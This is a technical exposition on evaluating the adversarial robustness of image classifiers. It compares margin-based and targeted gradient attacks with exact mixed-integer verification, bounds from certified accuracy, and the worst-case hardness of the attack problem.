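Write Mⱼ(δ) for the margin of wrong class j after the change δ:

Mⱼ(δ) = fⱼ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

Suppose the pair (j\*, δ\*) maximises Mⱼ(δ) over all wrong classes j and all changes δ in the perturbation set. Then δ\* also maximises the 0/1 loss over that set (Robey and colleagues, Proposition 1).

The proof has two cases. If the highest margin is positive, class j\* has a higher score than the true class at x + δ\*, so the classifier gets that input wrong and its 0/1 loss is 1, the maximum. If the highest margin is negative, all the margins are negative, so the true class has the highest score at every allowed input. The 0/1 loss is then 0 for every allowed change, and δ\* is as good as any other.

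The published proof leaves out the case where the highest margin is exactly zero, which is a tie. The result still holds if ties always count as errors, as Le and colleagues count them, or always count as correct answers. But if the software breaks ties by class number, one maximiser may be an error while another is not.

The argument assumes nothing about the network except that its answer is the highest-scoring class. It depends only on the sign of the margin, so it covers any loss that is positive for every error and negative for every correct answer. The margin keeps this property when it is divided by a positive quantity or computed from probabilities instead of scores. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its values for correct and wrong answers overlap.

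An attacker can split the maximisation into K − 1 separate problems, one for each wrong class, and compare the results. An attack aimed at one chosen class is called a targeted attack. If an example is vulnerable, some allowed change gives some class j a positive margin, so the exact maximum for class j is also positive and the attack that targets j succeeds. The K − 1 targeted attacks therefore form a tight suite if each finds the global maximum for its class. They don't all need to succeed on a given example, and those aimed at classes that no allowed change can produce will fail however well they search.

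Gradient ascent does not guarantee finding the maximum, since it can stop at a local one. Changing the loss does not make the problem easier in general either. The sign of the highest margin decides whether the example is vulnerable, so a method that always found the exact maximum would be a complete verifier, with a complete verifier's running times. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker can now maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods. They are right about the objective, but their proposition doesn't guarantee that such a method reaches the maximum. Robey's 2024 dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes the same result and leaves an analysis of BETA's convergence to future work.

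The size of the margin is also a poor measure of robustness across a test set. Suppose that the highest margins for two test examples are −5 and +1 for one classifier, and −1 and −1 for another. The first classifier has the lower average, −2 against −1, so it looks more robust, but its worst-case error is 50% and the other's is zero. Le and colleagues prove that any loss that always ranks classifiers by their worst-case error must be the 0/1 loss, apart from a positive scaling factor and a constant for each label. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy ranks in the opposite order to classification error. An evaluator can use the margin to find inputs, but must then count how many the classifier gets wrong.

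### Linear classifiers and MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues had already proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD on the margin of each wrong class in turn, in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). They proved that it finds an optimal attack within K − 1 restarts if the perturbation set is convex and the scores are linear in the input throughout that set. Robey and colleagues note that their own proposition holds for any network, whereas this theorem requires linearity. But the theorem also proves that gradient ascent reaches the maximum, which the later proposition assumes.

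When class scores are linear, the margin, which is the difference between two scores, is also linear. A linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its highest value, so ascent with suitable steps reaches that value from any starting point. Many attacks instead maximise the largest of the K − 1 margins in a single run. The largest of several linear functions is convex, and a convex function can have separate local maxima at different corners of the set, some lower than others.

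For an ℓ∞ budget the maximum has a closed form. Let class k have the score wₖ·x + bₖ. Changing entry i of the input by δᵢ changes the margin of class j by δᵢ times the i-th entry of wⱼ − w_y. The best choice is ε with the sign of that entry, which adds ε times its absolute value, so

highest Mⱼ = Mⱼ(0) + ε · ‖wⱼ − w_y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The example is vulnerable exactly when this is positive for at least one wrong class (leaving ties aside), and K − 1 short calculations settle the question. For an ℓ2 budget, Euclidean length replaces the sum. In the three-class example above, the formula gives −1 + 0.8 × √2 = 0.13 for the third class, which confirms that the diagonal move succeeds.

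### A case where the largest margin stalls

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes. The clean input is the origin, and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.3, so it can change each coordinate by at most 0.3. The true class always scores 1, class 1 scores 4x₁, and class 2 scores 0.9 + 0.1x₂. At the origin, class 1 scores 0 and class 2 scores 0.9, so the classifier is correct and class 2 has the second-highest score.

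The closed form gives a highest margin of −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 for class 1 and −0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.07 for class 2. The example is therefore vulnerable, but only through class 1. Gradient ascent from the origin ends in different places depending on the loss:

| Loss | Final input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest wrong score minus true score | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.93 | right |
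| Margin of class 2 | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.93 | right |
| Margin of class 1 | (0.3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.9 | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | (0.3, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.93 | wrong |

Ascent on the largest wrong score raises the score of class 2, because that is the largest wrong score at the start. That score doesn't depend on x₁, so the attack never changes x₁ and stalls at 0.93. The attack would have succeeded if it had found the global maximum of the same loss, so the failure is due entirely to the search.

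With random starts, the attack succeeds only if it starts where class 1 already leads class 2, which is true of one eighth of the perturbation set. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.875^10, or 26%, whereas targeting class 1 works from every start.

Cross-entropy also works from every start, because its gradient includes every wrong class in proportion to its probability and so pushes x₁ upwards even while class 2 leads. The final cross-entropy is 1.15, above ln 3 = 1.10, so an error is certain. Here cross-entropy finds an error that ascent on the largest margin misses, whereas in the example of Robey and colleagues the margin finds the error and the exact maximiser of cross-entropy is correctly classified. A suite that contains both losses succeeds in both cases, which is a reason to mix losses even though one has the better theoretical guarantee.

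Gowal and colleagues measured how often such stalls occur in a million random linear problems with three classes. Ascent on the largest margin with two random starts succeeded on 96.16% of the vulnerable inputs, while MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. The failures of largest-margin ascent all came from inputs with only one reachable wrong class, where it succeeded 92.39% of the time. They expect good classifiers to have few reachable wrong classes. If so, the weakness would matter most for the networks that are hardest to attack.

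### Real networks

Gowal and colleagues say that their guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which are not linear. They argue that adversarial training makes networks behave almost linearly near the data, so targeting each class should still help. Their results agree with this for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the same number of gradient evaluations for ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted. The last column counts an image as broken if PGD, MultiTargeted or a combination of them succeeded.

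| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | All bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's group, ε = 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group, ε = 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang's group, ε = 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

Gowal and colleagues examined how the gradients of these networks vary near test images and found that the MNIST network was the least linear. They conclude that the number of restarts matters more on that network than the choice of loss. On all three networks, the bundle also broke a few images that MultiTargeted had missed, so none of the MultiTargeted runs was tight.

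The choice of loss can change which defence appears better. Xie's group added "denoising" blocks to an ImageNet network, and the modified network looked more robust than the standard one under ordinary PGD but about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Gao and colleagues compared three losses in a 20-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The attack success rate was 48.27% with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the largest margin and 51.36% with a separate margin for each class, though the last figure required several runs per image. They also tried six ways of rescaling the margin, including the one AutoAttack uses. The plain margin broke 5,219 of the 10,000 test images and AutoAttack's version broke 5,078, but each rescaling broke one to five images that the plain margin missed. These differences came from the gradients, since most of the rescalings keep the sign of the margin and an exact search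 would have given identical results.

Targeting every wrong class takes one run per class, or 999 runs per image on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues therefore target only the few wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-100, targeting three classes was 99.49% as successful as targeting all 99 wrong classes and took 3.11% of the computation. However, the guarantee no longer holds with this shortcut. In the linear case above, an attack limited to the highest-scoring wrong class would target class 2 and miss the error.

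A loss with no guarantee can also do better in a limited search. Xia and colleagues used genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and selects formulas, to look for losses that make PGD cause more misclassifications. On ten adversarially trained networks, the best formulas lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more than the best hand-designed loss. For one network, from Sehwag's group, accuracy was 57.42% with cross-entropy, 56.43% with the largest margin and 54.76% with the new loss. Some of the simplified formulas that Xia and colleagues published do not refer to the true class. One rises as the probability of the leading class falls, whichever class that is, so it is highest when the network is least confident. Its exact maximiser could easily be an image that the network classifies correctly. The comparison did not include a hand-designed loss with a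 separate margin for each class, so it does not show that these formulas would beat MultiTargeted.

No single loss has proved best in every case. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the largest margin was the most reliable loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between the two within a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) measures the margin between probabilities and reports that its attack outperforms earlier single attacks. Gao and colleagues had found that this version broke slightly fewer images than the plain margin (5,172 against 5,219), so the best scale for the margin probably depends on the rest of the attack.

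### BETA against AutoAttack

BETA applies the proposition almost directly. For each wrong class, it starts from a random point in the perturbation set and tries to increase that class's margin. At every step it passes the margin's gradient to a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each pixel. It then projects the result back into the set. After the last step, it returns the final point with the highest margin across all the wrong classes. As printed, the algorithm compares only these final points, so it would miss an error found at an earlier step but lost by the last.

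Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine CIFAR-10 networks that were among the most robust on the RobustBench leaderboard. The networks came from groups led by Wang, Rebuffi, Gowal, Huang and Pang. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it usually give the depth and width. The budget was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. BETA took 30 steps from a single start for each class. AutoAttack, the suite behind the leaderboard, ran with its default settings, which Robey and colleagues give as 100 steps and five restarts.

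| Network | Accuracy under BETA | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 70.78% | 70.69% | 0.09 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-28-10 | 67.37% | 67.31% | 0.06 |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-70-16 | 66.75% | 66.58% | 0.17 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-70-16 | 66.27% | 66.11% | 0.16 |
| Huang 2022, WRN-A4 | 65.88% | 65.79% | 0.09 |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-106-16 | 64.73% | 64.64% | 0.09 |
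| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-70-16 (second entry) | 64.36% | 64.25% | 0.11 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-28-10 | 63.58% | 63.44% | 0.14 |
| Pang 2022, WRN-70-16 | 63.38% | 63.35% | 0.03 |

BETA was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack and came within 0.17 points of it on every network, a strong result for a single simple attack. But the result provides little evidence about cross-entropy, because AutoAttack already includes a targeted attack on a rescaled margin. Run alone for 30 steps, that targeted attack was as strong as BETA on Huang's network and slightly stronger on the other eight.

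Robey and colleagues compared BETA with cross-entropy more directly on smaller networks they trained themselves, and the results were mixed. They saved each network at its most robust point and again at the end of training. For the network trained with 10-step PGD, accuracy at the most robust point was 46.74% under 10-step PGD and 43.64% under 10-step BETA. At the end of training, it was 39.90% under PGD and 40.21% under BETA, so BETA was the weaker attack even though it ran once for each of nine targets and PGD ran only once.

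On the leaderboard, AutoAttack broke more images than BETA on all nine networks, and every image it broke is vulnerable. On a test set of 10,000 images, BETA therefore missed at least 3 vulnerable images on Pang's network and at least 17 on one of Rebuffi's. By Proposition 1, an exact search would have found an error on each of these images, so BETA's gradient ascent did not reach the global maximum on them.

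The close agreement does not show that AutoAttack finds the true worst-case error. BETA and three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients of the same network, and some of them maximise nearly the same function, so they may all fail on an image whose gradients lead away from its errors. BETA may also have broken some images that AutoAttack missed, but Robey and colleagues do not report the combined error of the two.

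## Small networks whose worst-case error is known

Researchers need the true worst-case error, computed by a method that does not follow gradients, to count the vulnerable examples an attack misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake computed it for several small MNIST networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They rewrote each network as a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and ran a commercial solver on it.

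### A ReLU network as a set of constraints

Most of the operations in a typical image classifier are linear. Its layers compute weighted sums, and an ℓ∞ budget only requires each pixel to stay between two values. The exception is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let z be the unit's input and h its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

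h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and since h cannot be negative, neither can z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The variable a therefore indicates whether the unit is on, and for both values the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints and gives some wrong class a higher score than the true class.

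In a small example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1. The clean input is (0, 0). The network's one ReLU takes z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which lies between l = −3.5 and u = 0.5, and outputs h. The margin of the only wrong class is h − 0.4, and a positive margin means an error. When the ReLU is off, h is 0 and the margin is −0.4, so there is no error. When it is on, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1.9, which reaches 0.1 at (1, 1), so the solver returns that input as an adversarial example. If the margin were h − 0.6 instead, it would be at most −0.1, which would prove that the clean input is robust.

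A network with k undecided switches has up to 2^k combinations, far too many to try one by one, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem allows outputs that the real network can't produce. In the two-input network, it lets the unit output up to 0.25 at the clean input, although the real output there is 0. If the relaxed problem contains no error, no combination of switches does either, and the solver can discard them all at once. Otherwise it picks a switch, creates one subproblem with it off and another with it on, and repeats the procedure on each.

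The search must end because there are finitely many combinations, and fixing the position of every switch leaves only an ordinary linear program. The solver therefore either finds a misclassified input or rules out every combination, which makes it a complete verifier. But Tjeng and colleagues limited it to 1,200 seconds per image, so it could also stop without an answer.

### Bounds and running time

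The bounds l and u must be valid. If u were too small, the constraints would exclude inputs that the unit can receive, and the solver might wrongly certify robustness. Valid but loose bounds do not change the answer, but they make the relaxed problem less accurate and the search longer.

Good bounds can also remove switches. A unit needs no switch if u is zero or less, because it is then off for every allowed image, or if l is zero or more, because it is then always on. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. They then run a slower linear program only for units that are still undecided. They also drop any wrong class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

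The savings are large because the perturbation set is small. One of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, LPd-CNN_A, has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and 4,804 ReLUs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the bounds left an average of 121 ReLUs undecided per image. The solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching. It took 3.52 seconds per image on average, or about ten hours for the 10,000 test images. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the perturbation set, the average time rose to 57.96 seconds.

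### How many errors PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues verified LPd-CNN_A at four budgets, determining for every test image whether any allowed change could make the network misclassify it. They used a separately trained copy of the network for each budget, and all four were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table compares the exact error with the error under PGD. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one excludes images that the network gets wrong without any change.

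| Budget ε | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed | Missed, excluding images already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 19.9% | 42.7% |

PGD missed 27 images at the smallest budget and 976 at the largest. The final column measures the attack's strength better, because images the network already misclassifies need no attack. At ε = 0.4, some allowed change fools the network on 2,285 of the images it normally gets right, and PGD found such a change for only 1,309 of them. Each row describes a different network, so we can't tell how much of the trend comes from the larger budget and how much from training the network for that budget.

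Comparisons between networks are also unreliable when an attack misses adversarial examples. At ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 4.11% for LPd-CNN_A and 4.10% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The exact error of LPd-CNN_A is 4.38%. For the other network, the solver ran out of time on some images and could only show that the error is between 4.21% and 7.21%. The adversarially trained network may therefore be as robust as LPd-CNN_A or much less robust.

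PGD is a single attack, so the table does not show how many errors a suite would have missed. Different attacks, or more restarts of PGD, might have found many of the errors PGD missed, depending on why it missed them.

### Why PGD misses errors

An attack may miss an error even when it is run from many starting points. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a handwritten eight with a budget of 0.1, taking 200 steps from each of ten random starts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify the image as a two.

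In the two-input network above, PGD can reach the error only if it starts in the small triangle in the corner near (1, 1). The ReLU is off wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5, which is 31/32 of the perturbation set. The margin is constant there, so its gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Ten uniformly random starts all miss the triangle 73% of the time.

With more inputs, a random start is much less likely to hit the corner. Suppose there are ten inputs and, as in the two-input case, the unit switches on only when they fall short of their maximum by a total of less than 0.5. A uniformly random start then lands where the unit is on about once in 3.8 trillion attempts. Starting from a random corner would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. In a real network, other units also supply gradients, but these may lead away from the corner.

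Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a basin of attraction, a region from which its steps lead to an error. They expected these basins to be small for images that are only just vulnerable. To test this, they used the solver to find the smallest budget at which each MNIST image becomes vulnerable, then ran PGD once per image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest budget was far below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that budget approached ε. The errors that PGD misses are therefore mostly ones that would disappear if the budget were slightly smaller.

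Tjeng and colleagues point out that, because of this pattern, a network could look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable at the same budget if training placed many of its errors just inside that budget.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for causes that an attacker could correct. They identify three:

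- **The loss is almost zero.** As noted earlier, the gradient of cross-entropy can then round to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average loss was 0.0011 on images where a one-step attack failed and 0.0643 where it succeeded. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class gives a larger loss and a usable gradient.
- **ReLUs switch on or off during the attack.** A gradient passes only through units that are on at the current image, but the next step may change which units those are. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs in the same network. Lee and Chandrakasan keep the real ReLUs when they run the network forwards, but use a smooth approximation when they compute gradients.
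- **The attack needs more steps.** A CIFAR-10 network that they trained with unusually strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the advantage was an illusion. Starting PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly reduces the number of steps needed.

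Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus solves the two-input problem. The approximation's slope is small but positive even where the ReLU is off. PGD uses the sign of this slope, so it increases both inputs from any starting point and reaches (1, 1).

To see how much these corrections help, Lee and Chandrakasan retrained LPd-CNN_A for a budget of 0.4 and computed its exact robust accuracy, 52.40%. Ordinary PGD with five random starts gave an estimate of 54.96%, missing 5.4% of the vulnerable images. A bundle of five PGD variants with different corrections gave 54.09%, missing 3.6%. The bundle therefore missed about a third fewer images than ordinary PGD with the same number of runs. Lee and Chandrakasan accept that the remaining misses may have causes they have not found.

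They also tested three networks that Tjeng and colleagues had studied, so the results can be compared on the same weights. The true error is given as a range when the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Dataset and budget | PGD (Tjeng and colleagues) | PGD, five starts | Five PGD variants | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.70% | 21.04% | 22.65% | 24.12% to 24.19% |
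| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.23% | 48.24% | 48.82% | 49.84% to 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76.52% | 76.51% | 77.14% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

None of the suites reached the true worst-case error, but on the MNIST network the share of vulnerable images missed fell from about 18% to 13% and then to 6%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, five starts found no more errors than the earlier PGD run, but the variants did. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute most of the improvement to smoothing the ReLUs on MNIST and to correcting the near-zero loss on CIFAR-10. A suite with only one of these corrections would therefore have done well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

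### Searching the switches instead of the image

A complete verifier is also an attack, because any adversarial example it finds is valid even if it never finishes the proof for other images. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for further images on every network they tested. On a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, it ran out of time on 16.45% of the test images but still raised the known error from PGD's 11.51% to 14.36%.

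The solver can find these errors because it searches over which ReLUs are on and which are off. In the two-input network, PGD has to reach the corner by small steps from a point where the gradient is zero. The solver sets the ReLU to "on" and solves the resulting linear problem, whose best point is that corner, so neither the distance from the starting image nor the lack of a gradient matters.

Branch-and-bound attacks adapt this search for cases where a full proof would take too long. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use fast bounds computed on graphics processors to decide which combinations of switches look most promising. They explore those first, guided by the results of gradient attacks that take little compute. Their method found adversarial examples for hard images on which attacks that search the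 image directly had failed.

Such an attack is a useful addition to a suite because a search over switches can succeed where the gradients are useless. However, it lacks the verifier's guarantee, because if it keeps only the most promising branches and finds no error in them, the branches it dropped may still contain one.

### What NP-completeness implies

No known method avoids long searches on every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that attacking ReLU classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any change to a given input, within a given budget, alters a given network's answer. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed change quickly by running the network. It is NP-complete because a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

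The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. A ReLU network can compute such a formula. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or not q or r" has the value

1 − max( 0, 1 − ( p + (1 − q) + r ) )

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. If c₁ to c_k are the values of k clauses, then max(0, c₁ + … + c_k − (k − 1)) is 1 exactly when every clause is true. One can therefore build a network that changes its answer only if the formula is true, and give the attacker a perturbation set that contains every assignment. An attack that always finds an existing error would then solve 3SAT. (A full proof must also deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

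Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time attack can find an error on every vulnerable example of every ReLU network. The same holds for any fixed suite of such attacks, since running them one after another is itself a polynomial-time attack. Marro and Lombardi add that proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. An adversarial example can be checked quickly, but no known type of robustness proof is always short.

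The theorem doesn't establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network. Marro and Lombardi built their networks to encode formulas, without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and they stress that the result concerns the worst case. In the same paper, a pool of seven attacks came within a few per cent of the exact distances to the nearest error on small networks. Solvers still settled LPd-CNN_A in seconds per image. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a suite is tight on an ordinary classifier.

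### Bracketing larger networks

On larger networks the solver leaves too many images undecided to give the exact worst-case error, but the proofs it completes still limit how many vulnerable images a suite can have missed. The worst-case error lies between the bundled error and 1 − certified accuracy, so the missed images make up at most the difference between the two. Dividing this difference by 1 − certified accuracy gives the largest possible share of vulnerable images that the suite missed. The share is this large only if every undecided image is vulnerable.

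Gowal and colleagues provide such brackets for PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts. They counted an image as an error if their solvers timed out on it. For their best MNIST networks, the worst-case error was between 2.11% and 2.23% at a budget of 0.1, and between 10.34% and 14.88% at 0.4. PGD therefore missed at most 5.4% of the vulnerable images at the smaller budget and at most 30.5% at the larger. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case error was between 65.23% and 67.96% at a budget of 8/255.

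Melis and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 was an earlier example, report both accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy in five settings. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. The last two columns again follow from the reported figures.

| Dataset and budget | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap (points) | Most AutoAttack can have missed | Same, excluding images already wrong |
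|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | 4.1% | 24.9% |

On the MNIST network with the smaller budget, AutoAttack missed at most two of the 10,000 test images, so the error it found was equal or very close to the true worst-case error. It was also close on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the other settings, AutoAttack could have missed a substantial number of images, but the bounds do not show that it missed any.

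The size of the gap depends on the network and the verifier as well as the attack. Melis and colleagues compared three training methods in CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training by Mao and colleagues. They used the same teacher network, training procedure and verifier for all three. AD-CERT is their own method, RSLAD-CERT is a variant of it, and CC-DIST is an earlier method by De Palma. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then certified accuracy.

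| Dataset and budget | AD-CERT | RSLAD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.38% / 65.20% | 68.27% / 64.36% | 69.97% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.46% / 35.60% | 36.50% / 35.19% | 35.69% / 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.68% / 27.68% | 30.90% / 27.14% | 32.66% / 23.57% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CC-DIST network did best under AutoAttack and worst under verification. Its true robust accuracy is between 59.80% and 69.97%, and the AD-CERT network's is between 65.20% and 68.38%, so either could be more robust.

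An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues shows how much of a gap can come from the verifier. For the network with 500 hidden units, their solver could only place the worst-case error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second, and rescaled the rest. The ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range for the worst-case error narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The known errors increased slightly, and most of the previously undecided images turned out to be robust.

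### Why certified networks are a favourable sample

Researchers obtain narrow brackets mainly by training networks for verification, often with the interval arithmetic described above. During training, the program adjusts the weights until the lowest possible score for the true class exceeds the highest possible score for each wrong class. Interval bounds are loose for an ordinary network, but this training changes the network so that they become tighter. For the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained this way and tested at a budget of 0.3, interval arithmetic alone showed that the worst-case error was at most 8.21%. The solver, which takes far more computation, lowered that bound only to 8.05%.

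Such training leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch within the perturbation set. At a budget of 0.1, LPd-CNN_A had 121 undecided ReLUs per image and the solver needed 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 546 ReLUs and 135.74 seconds for the adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Fewer switches also make attacks easier, because the scores are closer to linear over the perturbation set. Gradients stay accurate farther from the point where they are computed, and there are fewer places where an attack could miss an isolated error. A suite that comes close to the true worst-case error on a certified network may therefore miss more on an ordinary one.

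However, certified training alone does not make attacks reliable. All four copies of LPd-CNN_A were trained this way, and PGD still missed a fifth of the vulnerable images at the largest budget.

Networks without a useful bracket are often the better classifiers. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified network of Melis and colleagues classifies 53.69% of unaltered images correctly. Its adversarially trained teacher classifies 73.55% correctly and also has the higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 41.99%. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, as with the teacher at 2/255, and the same was true in the other three settings.

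Gowal and colleagues met the same problem on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. With a budget of 1/255, their certified network had a worst-case error between 90.88% and 93.87%. That range is narrow, but the network was very inaccurate even without an attack, misclassifying 84.04% of the unaltered images. An adversarially trained network had an error of only 70.03% under PGD, but they could not prove any useful upper limit on its worst-case error.

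### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

The upper end of the bracket depends on a proof that may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds the result of each operation, which makes the order of operations matter. In single precision, a 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting the large numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce different scores on different machines.

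In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that a verifier that correctly bounds the output of the ideal network may not correctly bound the output of the deployed network. A proof about the ideal network may therefore not hold for the deployed one. They also built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

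Somebody has to design such a network on purpose. In an ordinary classifier, rounding errors are tiny and can change the answer only where two classes have almost equal scores. Certified accuracy is therefore probably close to correct for networks from a trusted source. If the source of the weights is unknown, the proof may be worthless unless it accounts for the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

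Mixed-integer solvers add a further risk because they also round numbers and accept solutions that meet the constraints only to within a small tolerance. Tjeng and colleagues mention numerical problems from weights of very different sizes as one reason to set the smallest ones to zero. An evaluator can catch a false adversarial example by running the deployed network on it, as the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 did. There is no equally simple check for a false proof. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, the proof does not hold for the deployed network, but if no attack succeeds, the error may go unnoticed.

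## Seven attacks compared with exact distances, 2023

Tjeng and colleagues counted the errors that PGD missed at only one budget per network. An evaluator can calculate the worst-case error at every budget from the smallest budget at which each image becomes vulnerable. Marro and Lombardi computed these smallest budgets for 18 small networks and compared them with the results of seven attacks.

### Distance and worst-case error

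For an image x, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

d = min { ‖δ‖ : the classifier gets x + δ wrong }

If the classifier already gets x wrong, d is 0. The image is vulnerable at budget ε exactly when d ≤ ε, so

worst-case error at ε = share of test images with d ≤ ε

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness against ε in this way instead of reporting it at one budget. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at 4/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one has lower error throughout the first set and the other has lower error throughout the second.

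Some attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, instead of any such change within a budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that the distance D that such an attack returns is an upper bound on d, because the attack has found a misclassified input at that distance. For a suite, D is the shortest distance that any of its attacks returns, and the suite misses an image at budget ε when d ≤ ε < D.

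Suppose five images have true distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.097 and 0.15, and every distance a suite returns is 4% too long. At ε = 0.1, four images are vulnerable, but the suite finds only three because its distance for the fourth is about 0.101. At ε = 0.08, three images are vulnerable and the suite finds all three. A suite can therefore be tight at one budget even if all its distances are too long, but to be tight at every budget it needs exact distances.

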